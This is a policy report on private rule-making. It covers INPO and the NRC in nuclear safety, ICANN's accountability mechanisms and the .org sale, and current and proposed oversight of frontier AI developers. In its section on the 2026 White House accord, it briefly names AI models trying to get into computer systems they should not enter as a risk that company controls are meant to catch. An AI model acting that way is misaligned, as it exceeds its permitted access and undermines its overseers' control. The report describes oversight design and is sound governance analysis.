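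Pate's letter probably hastened the change at the top, but Philadelphia Electric had other reasons to act. The plant earned nothing while it was shut, and NRC chairman Zech (1988) told a senator that permission to restart depended on substantial changes at every level of the company. The letter is clearer evidence that peer pressure had little effect on an executive who did not mind his peers' opinion. INPO diagnosed the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but the reactors stopped only after a tip to the NRC and a government order.

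### How the NRC came to rely on INPO

The NRC began relying on INPO within three years of INPO's founding. Starting in 1979, the NRC sent teams of 6 to 10 experienced inspectors to examine how plants were managed. They visited 10 plants in 1981. In 1982 the NRC cut the program to three to six visits a year, because INPO was doing similar evaluations that the NRC's own staff considered more comprehensive.

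The NRC replaced what remained of the program in 1985, after a string of equipment failures and operator errors knocked out the system that supplied water to the steam generators at Davis-Besse. One of the NRC's management teams had examined the plant the summer before. From 1985 on, the NRC's special inspections concentrated on equipment, which left more of the examination of management to INPO.

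In 1982 Congress told the NRC to set rules or guidance for training nuclear workers. In 1985 the NRC chose to rely on INPO's accreditation of utilities' training courses instead of writing a binding rule. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had required binding instructions. The NRC issued a rule in 1993, but it still accepts INPO accreditation as a way to comply.

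The accrediting board has 16 to 24 members from the industry, universities and training outside the nuclear field, along with people the NRC nominates. A panel of five decides each case, and three of the five must come from outside the utilities. Programs need renewal every six years, and the NRC reviews the process annually. Place told Gallier that accreditation is the only part of INPO's work tied directly to NRC regulation. INPO's authority over accreditation is close to what Jessica Green calls delegated authority, since the NRC could stop accepting its accreditation. Its authority in the rest of its work remains entrepreneurial, though the NRC's powers strengthen it.

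In 1991 the GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The NRC's resident inspectors, who work full-time at each plant, had to read INPO's reports but could not take copies or base enforcement on them. The GAO was more critical of how the NRC handled warnings. The NRC issued about 90 public notices a year about possible safety problems, but over two years it had dropped about 12 others because INPO had already alerted the industry. One of the dropped notices concerned faulty pressure-relief valves at three plants.

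Utilities received the information whether it came from the NRC or INPO, but the public did not see what only INPO sent out. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent. Tom Walsh, co-chair of a group that wanted to close the Nine Mile Point 1 reactor in New York, complained to the government that an industry group had become the industry's watchdog and that the public had lost the scrutiny the law promised it.

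### The secrecy of INPO's reports

INPO does not publish its evaluations, its grades or its analyses of mishaps. Its officials told GAO that workers would be less candid if their words might appear in a newspaper. They also argued that a utility facing public criticism would do only what the rules required. This argument has some force, because INPO measures plants against a standard of excellence, and a list of a good plant's shortcomings against that standard could look alarming.

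The Critical Mass Energy Project, part of Public Citizen, asked the NRC in 1984 to release analyses of mishaps that it had received from INPO. The NRC refused. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. It held that the government may keep secret information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally make public. Critical Mass argued that the NRC should not be able to withhold reports it had the power to demand. The majority replied that freedom of information law does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public.

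In December 1993 Critical Mass compared some of INPO's confidential reports with the NRC's public ones. It found operational problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor published, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. The NRC did not necessarily miss violations, since INPO also criticizes legal practices, and checking would require both sets of reports.

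Secrecy also makes INPO hard for the public to judge. Its members can see whether it grades fairly and whether poor plants improve. NEIL gets the reports, and the NRC can read them. People who live near a reactor don't have access, so they can't question a grade or even learn that INPO gave one. Peach Bottom's neighbors found out about its grades of 5 only because the company sent Pate's letter to a public agency.

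### Did INPO make the plants safer?

American reactors became much more reliable after the 1979 accident. They produced about 60 percent of their possible output in 1980 and more than 90 percent by the late 2000s. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by 1990. By the 2000s, most reactors had none in a given year. The combined radiation dose of all workers at an average reactor fell from about 790 person-rem in 1980 to about 110 in 2005.

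Output measures reliability and is a poor guide to safety. Automatic shutdowns are a better one, because each means that something went wrong and puts strain on safety equipment. Rees and the industry's executives give INPO much of the credit, and Camacho cites a 1998 MIT modeling study that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. There are at least three other explanations.

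The NRC also changed after Three Mile Island, putting resident inspectors at every plant, tightening operator licensing, and ordering changes to equipment, emergency procedures and control rooms. Many American reactors in 1980 had been running for less than ten years, and their crews were still learning. Later gains in output came partly from refueling less often, and several of the weakest plants closed in the 1990s, which raised the average.

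The other explanation is ownership. Starting in the late 1990s, states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that kept the profits from running them well. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) estimated that deregulation and consolidation raised reactors' operating performance by about 10 percent. Catherine Hausman (2014) compared reactors that were sold with those that were not and found that safety improved after the sales.

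Timing helps to separate these explanations. Automatic shutdowns fell mostly in the 1980s, before any plants were sold, so INPO, the NRC or experience must explain most of that drop. Output as a share of capacity rose by only about 10 percentage points in the 1980s and by more than 20 in the 1990s. INPO's effect is hard to separate from the NRC's because both began their new work at the same time and covered every plant. With no American reactors outside INPO for comparison, nobody can say how much membership improved performance.

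The record of serious accidents does not settle the question either. US commercial nuclear plants had one core meltdown in roughly 450 reactor-years up to Three Mile Island (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and none in about 4,500 since. If the early rate had been one in 450 and nothing had improved, the chance of no meltdown since would be less than 1 in 10,000. But if the true rate had always been one in 4,500, and the industry had been unlucky early on, that chance would be better than one in three. A single accident is too little evidence to choose between the two explanations.

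In the autumn of 2001, NRC staff suspected corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant and drafted an order to shut it for inspection. Senior officials let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid from the cooling water had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid. Only a stainless steel lining about as thick as a pencil was holding in the radioactive coolant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner expense. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed this and said that there were adequate technical grounds for the delay, according to ProPublica's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Help With the Fine Print*.

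INPO also failed at Davis-Besse. The corrosion had been going on for several years, long enough for INPO's inspectors to have visited on their usual cycle. The plant's staff had seen rust and deposits of dried boric acid but had not traced them to their source. Davis-Besse's managers had every incentive that Rees describes to fix the problem, including the industry's shared fate, but this was not enough to make them clean the reactor lid. INPO responded sensibly afterward, telling its members about the hole and what had led to it, and publishing principles for a strong safety culture in 2004.

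The case also shows a weakness in relying on two inspectors. INPO and the NRC were both inspecting the same plant, and each could take some reassurance from the other's oversight, so both could miss the hole even if the industry had captured neither.

### Start-ups and a smaller NRC

In 2026 some companies planning new kinds of reactor are hesitating to join INPO. Camacho asked all nine firms in a Department of Energy pilot program for advanced reactors. Only one, Natura Resources, was in INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join as early as this year. Aalo Atomics said it was "too early" to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. Deep Fission and Last Energy left the possibility open, and the other four gave no clear answer or did not respond.

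Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers have never seen INPO improve a plant's reliability and tend to regard it as more red tape. The start-ups also have a reasonable point, because INPO developed its methods for large reactors cooled by ordinary water, and many start-ups have nothing to inspect yet. Not every company has refused. Eleven reactor suppliers are in the program, and INPO has signed confidentiality agreements with seven more. In July TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as an operating member.

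Still, the pilot program weakens each of the pressures that kept the utilities cooperating. Its reactors can run with the Energy Department's authorization instead of an NRC license, so the NRC's training rule need not apply. Start-ups compete for investors and guard their designs, which makes them less willing to share what went wrong. A young company with one small reactor also has less to lose from an industry-wide shutdown than a utility with a dozen large ones, although an accident at its reactor could still hurt the whole industry. Place told Gallier that INPO had not yet decided what to do about these reactors.

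NRC staff have recommended cutting direct safety inspections at operating plants by 38 percent and security inspection hours by about half, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The inspectors who work full-time at each plant would stay. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended the plan by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and he told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". In March he also committed the NRC to applying principles from an INPO guide to its own management, Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports.

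Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, objects that Japan's 2011 Fukushima meltdown followed years of collusion between government and the plant's operator, including self-inspections that overlooked problems (Nilsen 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*). An NRC employee told Nilsen that the NRC's inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants themselves had missed.

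Nieh may be right that INPO looks more deeply into how a plant is run, but the argument holds only if INPO would work as well with a weaker NRC behind it. Peach Bottom is evidence that it would not. Philadelphia Electric ignored INPO's deeper inspection for more than two years and gave way to the NRC, which could close its reactors.

### Nuclear power and aviation

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation. They conclude that industry groups were key to improving safety in both, and that voluntary initiatives could do the same for advanced AI by using the companies' own expertise and resources. They make five recommendations to industry groups and two to national regulators. INPO's record partly supports their optimism, but an accident at one nuclear plant could hurt every utility,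 and it is unclear whether AI developers are tied together in the same way.

Aviation has another way to get people to report their own mistakes. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses and errors to a confidential system that NASA runs. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license. NASA removes the names and publishes the reports so outsiders can study them. Reporting is voluntary, but pilots have good reason to do it because the FAA could otherwise punish them.

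## What held ICANN to account before and after US government oversight ended?

INPO had much of its power over utilities because a government agency could close their reactors. ICANN also worked under a government agency, the US Department of Commerce, until the last contract between them expired on October 1, 2016. ICANN kept its power afterward because that power comes mostly from a list that everyone else on the internet relies on.

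### One list and a chain of contracts

ICANN coordinates the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into the numbers that computers use to find one another. To look up that name, a computer, usually one run by the user's internet provider, first contacts a root server to find the servers for .org. The .org servers direct it to the servers for example.org, which supply the website's number. Every root server publishes the same file, the root zone, which lists all the top-level domains (.org, .com, .de and so on) and the servers responsible for each.

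A top-level domain missing from that file works for hardly anyone. Some people have set up rival lists, but few providers use them because an address that only some people can reach isn't much use. In *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* (2000), the law professor Michael Froomkin argued that control of the file gives its holder a power that nobody else on the internet has.

ICANN decides which top-level domains to add, who runs each one and on what terms. It does this without any legal power to regulate. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), it holds no "governmentally authorized regulatory authority", but it can make contracts and enforce them. Its rules reach the public through a chain of these contracts:

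1. ICANN signs an agreement with a registry, the company or nonprofit that runs a top-level domain. Verisign runs .com, for example.
2. ICANN also accredits registrars, the shops that sell names to the public. A registry may sell only through them.
3. The registrar's contract with each customer has to include the terms that ICANN requires.

Since 1999, ICANN's chain of contracts has required anyone registering a .com name to accept its procedure for trademark disputes. If someone registers a well-known brand's name to sell it back, a private panel can transfer the name to the brand's owner. No legislature voted for this rule, though the loser can still go to court. A registry that breaks its agreement with ICANN can lose its domain to another operator, and it cannot take the business elsewhere because only one root is widely used. Country domains such as .de are mostly outside the chain,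 since many of their operators have no comparable contract with ICANN.

### From the 1998 policy paper to 2016

The US government paid for the early internet, and its contractors kept the lists of names and addresses. The Commerce Department first planned a binding regulation, but in June 1998 it published a nonbinding policy paper instead. The paper called for a new private nonprofit to take over the contractors' work. ICANN's founders incorporated it in California that September, and in November it signed a memorandum of understanding with the department.

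From 2000, a second contract covered the root zone. ICANN checked each request to change the zone, the Commerce Department authorized it, and Verisign made the edit. The department could therefore block any change, including the addition of a new top-level domain.

In September 2009 the two sides replaced the memorandum with an Affirmation of Commitments. The department stopped supervising ICANN's general performance, and ICANN promised regular public reviews of its accountability, security work and policies on new domains. Teams drawn from the people and organizations that take part in ICANN would do the reviews. The root zone contract continued.

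In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, the department said it would let that contract lapse too, on the condition that no government or intergovernmental organization took its place. Two economists, Thomas Lenard and Larry White, accepted that ICANN had made no major missteps but warned that it would lose its external accountability. *ICANN Chair Responds to TPI's ICANN Accountability Concerns* contains their article and a point-by-point answer from Crocker, ICANN's chair at the time. Four states sued to stop the handover in the last week before it took effect, and a federal judge in Texas refused to block it.

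### Did the government use ICANN to avoid its own procedures?

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a federal agency to publish a draft rule, take comments and defend the result in court. Froomkin argued that the Commerce Department had used ICANN to get around these requirements. If ICANN was making policy on the department's behalf, he reasoned, the department was making rules without the required procedure. If ICANN was making policy on its own account, the government had handed public power to a private company, which the constitutional nondelegation doctrine restricts.

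Joe Sims, the lawyer who had helped to set up ICANN, and his colleague Cynthia Bauerly replied that ICANN was a private body that coordinated a private network by contract and consensus. They argued that the Commerce Department did not direct ICANN's policies, so there was no government rule to review and no government power to delegate. Froomkin (2002), in *Form and Substance in Cyberspace*, answered that the US government was still asserting control over the domain name system. He proposed that ICANN give up policy and stick to technical coordination.

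The reply is strongest on routine matters, where the department usually approved what ICANN sent it. It is weaker on .xxx, a domain for pornography that the company ICM Registry wanted to run. In June 2005 ICANN's board agreed to negotiate a contract with ICM. That August a Commerce Department official wrote to ICANN that nearly 6,000 people had sent the department objections, and asked for a delay. Other governments also had doubts. The board turned ICM down in 2007. The department had made no rule and given no order, so a court would have had nothing to review, which was Froomkin's complaint.

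The end of the contract removed the legal basis for his argument, but the practical problem remains. People harmed by ICANN's decisions still have no right to the procedures that bind a federal agency, only to those in ICANN's bylaws.

### What replaced the Commerce Department

The department's successor is the Empowered Community, a legal body under California law that can enforce its rights against ICANN in court. It has five members, each of them a group within ICANN:

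- the registries that hand out internet numbers in each region of the world
- the operators of country domains
- the council for generic names such as .com, where registries and registrars have half the voting weight and business and noncommercial users the other half
- the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which speaks for ordinary internet users
- the Governmental Advisory Committee, in which more than 180 governments take part.

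A decision generally needs three members in favor and no more than one against. Recalling the whole board needs four in favor. According to Domain Incite, a trade news site, the threshold is meant to secure broad agreement without letting one group block the rest.

The governments' committee also advises the board directly, which is its more important role. If the governments agree on advice without formal objection, the board can reject it only by a 60 percent vote and must then look for a solution both sides can accept. If the board follows the advice, the governments cannot vote on any attempt by the Empowered Community to challenge the resulting decision, so that they do not help to judge a decision they asked for.

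The third replacement is the Independent Review Process, an existing arbitration process that ICANN strengthened in 2016. A person or company harmed by an ICANN decision can ask three outside arbitrators to rule on whether ICANN broke its bylaws or articles of incorporation. The arbitrators may not substitute their own judgment for a reasonable business decision by the board.

### How often the Empowered Community has used its powers

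| Power | Use so far |
|---|---|
| Appoint directors | Routine; it confirms people whom other groups have chosen |
| Approve changes to the fundamental bylaws | Used several times, most recently in summer 2026 |
| Reject a budget, plan or ordinary bylaw change | One petition, in 2026, which lapsed |
| Force the board to reconsider a decision | One petition, in 2025, which failed |
| Remove a director or recall the whole board | Never |

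Both petitions concerned the public reviews that ICANN promised in 2009. The 2016 bylaws made these reviews compulsory and generally require each one at least every five years. The last accountability review issued its report in May 2020, and ICANN put off the next one. In June 2025 ALAC asked the other members of the Empowered Community to help force ICANN to hold it. Domain Incite's *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* describes this as the first time any group had tried to use the community's powers against ICANN. No other member supported the request, and the operators of country domains objected.

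In May 2026 the board approved a bylaw change that allowed the pause to continue. ALAC petitioned to reject the change. In its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), it calculated that the next accountability review might not report until September 2029, nine years after the last, and accused ICANN of putting a profitable round of new domains ahead of its own bylaws. The petition needed one other member's backing within seven days and got none (Wheeler, 2026, *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period*). None of that year's budgets or plans drew a petition.

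The objectors had plausible reasons. The country operators argued that ICANN reviewed itself so often that the reviews had stopped being useful, and that it should first decide which ones it needed. The regional number registries asked their members for views and received none in favor of the petition, according to the Number Resource Organization's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026). That looks more like indifference than capture. But a body that rejects decisions only when several groups care at once will seldom act on a general question such as whether ICANN is accountable, because no group loses much from any one delay.

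The routine powers do work. In 2026, four members voted for changes to the fundamental bylaws on how often the community reviews the running of the root zone, and the governments abstained, according to ICANN's log of correspondence. Tripti Sinha, speaking for the board at the public forum on the changes, told the members that their approval would probably be straightforward (ICANN 2026).

### What the independent reviews achieved

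ICM Registry brought the first review case, over .xxx. In February 2010 the panel ruled for ICM by two to one, finding that ICANN's board had not applied its documented policy neutrally and fairly. The panel also held that its ruling was only advisory. ICANN followed it anyway and approved .xxx in March 2011, though its committee of governments still did not support the domain.

The .africa case tested ICANN's deference to governments. Two organizations applied to run the domain, and the African Union backed one of them. In 2013 the governments' committee advised ICANN to stop the other's application, from DotConnectAfrica, and the board did. A panel ruled in July 2015 that the board had broken its bylaws by accepting the advice without asking for the reasons behind it. ICANN then put DotConnectAfrica's application back into evaluation, where it failed because too few African governments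 supported it. The organization backed by the African Union began running .africa in 2017, which may have been the right result.

In the .web case, another applicant complained that Verisign had secretly financed the company that won an auction for the domain with a bid of $135 million. According to Afilias, which won the case, the panel found unanimously that ICANN had not dealt with the complaint fairly and openly. The panel left ICANN's board to decide who should run .web.

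The price-cap case is the clearest example of how much effect a ruling has had since 2016. Until 2019 the operator of .org could raise its wholesale price by at most 10 percent a year, so a $10 name could cost no more than about $26 after ten years. When ICANN proposed dropping the limit, IP Twins (2020), a domain management company, counted 3,252 public comments against the proposal and six in favor. ICANN's staff signed the new contract in June 2019 anyway. BTW Media reports that the contract still required notice of price rises and let customers renew for up to ten years before a rise took effect, but set no maximum price.

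Namecheap, a registrar that sells .org names, asked for a review in 2020. The panel ruled on December 23, 2022, nearly three years later, although under the bylaws a panel should take about six months. It found that ICANN had been too secretive and that the board, not the staff, should have made the decision. Domain Name Wire (2023) reports that ICANN accepted it had lost on these points and noted that it could decide what to do next.

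ICANN's bylaws call a panel's ruling final and binding, but they let the panel do little more than declare that ICANN violated the bylaws. In a later filing, ICANN (2024) quoted the panel's conclusion that it "lacks authority" to order the decision annulled. The panel could only recommend that the board reconsider. The board did so nearly two years later, and ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2024) records that it kept the contracts without price caps and asked the chief executive to consider whether the rules on who decides what could be clearer.

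Namecheap had by then asked for a second review, arguing that ICANN had failed to repair the breaches (Namecheap 2024). It has also sued ICANN, according to Domain Incite's *Namecheap sues ICANN over .org price caps*. Five years after the staff signed the contracts, the first review had led to a public finding that ICANN was at fault and a proper vote by the board, but the terms had not changed.

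The reviews give ICANN an incentive to follow its procedures, and their rulings are published with reasons. But each side normally pays its own lawyers, so a domain company may think a review worthwhile, while a charity that pays a few dollars more each year for its .org name will not.

### The sale of .org

Public Interest Registry (PIR), which operates .org, is a nonprofit that belongs to another nonprofit, the Internet Society. On November 13, 2019, less than five months after ICANN lifted the price cap, the Internet Society announced that it would sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price turned out to be $1.13 billion. The sale would make PIR a for-profit company. About 10 million names ended in .org, many of them belonging to charities.

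Nonprofits objected that the new owners could raise prices, or remove sites that governments or companies disliked. PIR would also take on up to $360 million of debt to help pay for its own purchase. Ethos promised to keep price rises to an average of 10 percent a year until 2027 and to set up a council to protect free expression. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet and once chaired ICANN, favored the deal (Botterman 2020).

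ICANN had a say because PIR's contract required its consent to a change of control, which ICANN could withhold if doing so was reasonable. It asked PIR for more information three times and extended its own deadline five times (ICANN, 2020). The body for regional number registries used its right as a member of the Empowered Community to ask for documents about the deal, but ICANN refused to release more information (Domain Incite, *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*).

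The California attorney general, Xavier Becerra, had also asked for documents in January. The attorney general supervises the state's charities, including ICANN. His office's letter of April 15, *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* (2020), first set out his authority over ICANN, then urged it to reject the transfer. ICANN's board, which was due to vote two days later, dropped the item from its agenda and agreed with the parties to postpone the decision until May 4.

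On April 30 the board refused consent. Its reasons included the debt, doubts about the proposed council's independence, and PIR's change from a public-interest body to one that had to satisfy investors. Another was that ICANN would have had to enforce Ethos's promises to .org customers, a role it had never tested (iTnews, *ICANN nixes ISOC .org deal with private equity firm Ethos Capital*). Ethos called the decision a "dangerous precedent" (Murphy 2020). Andrew Sullivan, the Internet Society's chief executive, complained that ICANN had taken too long and overstepped its role (CircleID 2020).

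### Which mechanism did the work?

The Empowered Community could not have stopped the sale of the .org registry directly. It can reject budgets and bylaw changes but not a decision on a contract, so it could only have threatened to remove directors, which it had never done. An independent review could have begun only after the board had consented to the sale, and the panel would have considered only whether the board had followed its bylaws. Public opposition counted for little on its own, as ICANN had shown in 2019 when it removed price caps on .org domains despite the objections in public comments.

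The remaining explanations are the consent clause and the attorney general. The clause gave ICANN the power to refuse the deal, and without it Becerra could not have asked ICANN to do so. His letter very probably decided how ICANN used that power. Domain Name Wire (2020) wrote that, unlike the deal's other opponents, the attorney general "has teeth", since he could go to court over whether ICANN was serving its charitable purpose. The sequence of events fits this account. But nobody outside ICANN knows how the directors would have voted on April 17 without the letter, and their three requests for information suggest that they already had doubts. In its statement, which TheDomains' *Miracles do happen* (2020) reproduces, the board listed the letter as one of several things it had considered.

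ICANN was therefore still subject to a government in 2020, even though US government oversight had ended. California's elected attorney general, using a power meant for charities, had more influence on a worldwide domain than the bodies designed to represent the world's internet users. He got a result that most .org customers seem to have wanted. But his power is a poor substitute for the Commerce Department's old veto over the root zone, because he cannot write rules for domain names or approve them in advance. He can step in only when ICANN may be neglecting its charitable duties, and another attorney general might have ignored the sale.

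### Who pays, and the domains of 2026

ICANN's regular income, roughly $145 million a year, comes mostly from the companies it contracts with. A registry pays about 26 cents a year for each name, and the registrar pays around 20 cents more. With some 170 million names in .com and .net, Verisign pays about $44 million, or 30 percent of the total. The contracts require these fees, so Verisign cannot withhold them in protest, but ICANN earns more when its registries sell more names.

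New domains also bring in money. In 2026 ICANN took applications for the first time since 2012 and charged $227,000 for each one (TechRadar's *Want to own a .slop domain?* (2026)). National Law Review's *ICANN Announces Reveal Day and Key Deadlines for 2026 New gTLD Round* (2026) counts 1,616 paid applications, which comes to about $367 million before refunds, or two and a half years of regular income. ICANN sets the fee to cover the program's costs, including legal risks, but the sum makes it easier to understand why ALAC thought the reviews had lost out.

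Applicants from North America and Europe submitted 85 percent of the bids, according to TechRadar's *Could .chatgpt and .claude be the next generation of web domains?* (2026). Google asked for more than 30 domains and OpenAI for 15, including .chatgpt. Seven applicants want .agi. In the 2012 round, rivals for the same name could hold a private auction and split the winner's money among the losers, so some applied mainly to be paid for withdrawing. ICANN has now closed that loophole by banning private settlements. Rivals who remain after evaluation go to an auction that ICANN runs, so a name that several qualified companies want will usually go to the richest of them.

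Outsiders have until March 16, 2027 to comment or object. ICANN (2026) accepts objections on a few legal grounds, such as confusion with another name, infringement of someone's rights or harm to a particular community. Governments can send early warnings to applicants and later advise the board to refuse. The 2012 round produced the .africa and .web disputes, and those who lose in this round will have the same review process, with the same limits on what a panel can order.

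## What private rule-making for frontier AI exists or is proposed?

FINRA can close a brokerage, and ICANN can take a domain away from the company that runs it. As of December 2026, no private body has comparable power over a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models. These companies mostly follow safety rules they wrote themselves. California, Illinois and the European Union have begun to add checks backed by law, but every version of a "FINRA for AI" is still only a proposal.

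### Company frameworks and the Frontier Model Forum

A frontier safety framework is a company's public plan for handling dangerous abilities in its own AI models. The company names those abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared these plans in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically include conditions for halting a model's release or development, a testing schedule, and a promise to test thoroughly enough not to underestimate the model's abilities. Twelve companies published frameworks in 2025, but the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) found that companies put them into practice unevenly.

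Each company writes its own framework and can change it. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Thomas).

State law has made part of this compulsory. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. SB 53 still lets each company choose its own danger thresholds. A developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law, but it can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

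Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. According to Thomas, every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to it. Members share information about threats and weaknesses in their models, and the Forum publishes guidance on testing. This resembles how INPO circulates lessons from mishaps, but the Forum does not inspect or grade its members. No government agency can veto its guidance, and xAI has stayed out without formal penalty.

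### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on September 29, 2026 fills a single page. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of checks, which The National Law Review lists:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and behavior during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and attempts by a model to get into computer systems it should not enter.
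2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator tests the same things independently.
4. A committee of independent directors reads the auditors' reports and makes sure that repairs happen.

American public companies have had to check their financial reporting in much this way since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Their accountants and auditors work to FASB's standards, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the audit firms. The accord copies that structure but omits the rules that make it effective, including a standard for auditors to apply, qualifications for them and a definition of their independence. Under the accord, the company picks and pays its auditor and need not publish the report.

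The White House and the companies agreed on deadlines at a December 3 meeting, according to CNA (2026). By December 31, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering other systems unexpectedly. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. An auditor hired at the end of December would have only a month before the committee's review, and the company might spend most of that month still writing the standards it is supposed to meet.

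No agency supervises the accord, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the text says it may later make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". President Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)).

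The government can still pressure developers in other ways. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, according to Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. The state has used this backstop power case by case, without a published safety rule that a company could follow or challenge.

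### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a standards body that would go further than the accord. OpenAI confirmed the plan on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

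The companies first wanted federal supervision. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to a report by The Information cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The new body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certification could fill one of the accord's gaps, since the accord does not define a qualified auditor.

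The planners had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, about becoming chief executive. They had not decided whether the body would test models itself or only write standards for others to apply. *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* (2026), an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, relays both details from The Information's reporting.

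As of early December, the three companies appear not to have launched the body, though their target date has not passed. The planners modeled it on FINRA, but without an agency to approve its rules or hear appeals, it would be closer to INPO. INPO started with the whole industry, whereas Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but are not among the companies planning this body. The planners have not explained what would happen to a member that broke the rules or a developer that declined to join.

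### State laws that use private evaluators

California and Illinois have passed laws that provide for private checks on AI developers. California's SB 813 covers independent verification organizations, which are private evaluators that a government licenses or registers to check developers against safety requirements. As Thomas described the bill in April, before it passed, a state commission would set standards for the evaluators and license them, and a developer that one of them verified could get some protection in lawsuits. Participation would be voluntary, and a developer that declined would forgo only that protection. AI companies would have no direct role in writing the standards, which Thomas considers a weakness because they know the most about their models.

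As under the Kyoto Protocol, the state decides who may check, and private firms do the checking.

California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take complaints about misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 uses outside audits to check large developers. Neither state has given a private body the power to write safety rules that every developer must follow.

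In a June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy recent state measures, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, into federal law and then bar the states from making their own rules. The blueprint would also strengthen the Commerce Department's small center for testing AI models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

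### Audit bills in Congress

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June 2026. It would require developers to report incidents, keep assessing the safety of their models and submit to independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model, including one used only inside a company, if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

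Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the bill with Obernolte, has been reworking it. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosures and audits where a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, so they will set the agenda from January, but President Trump can veto what they pass. Bills still pending when the old Congress ends will have to be reintroduced.

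Anthropic has circulated a draft bill to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft that borrows language from California's new laws. The draft builds on the company's June framework, which would cover only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The draft would require them to publish safety plans and test their models for serious risks.

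Under Anthropic's proposal, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours. INPO has similarly agreed to tell the NRC about serious problems that a utility did not disclose, but Anthropic's proposal would make reporting a legal duty.

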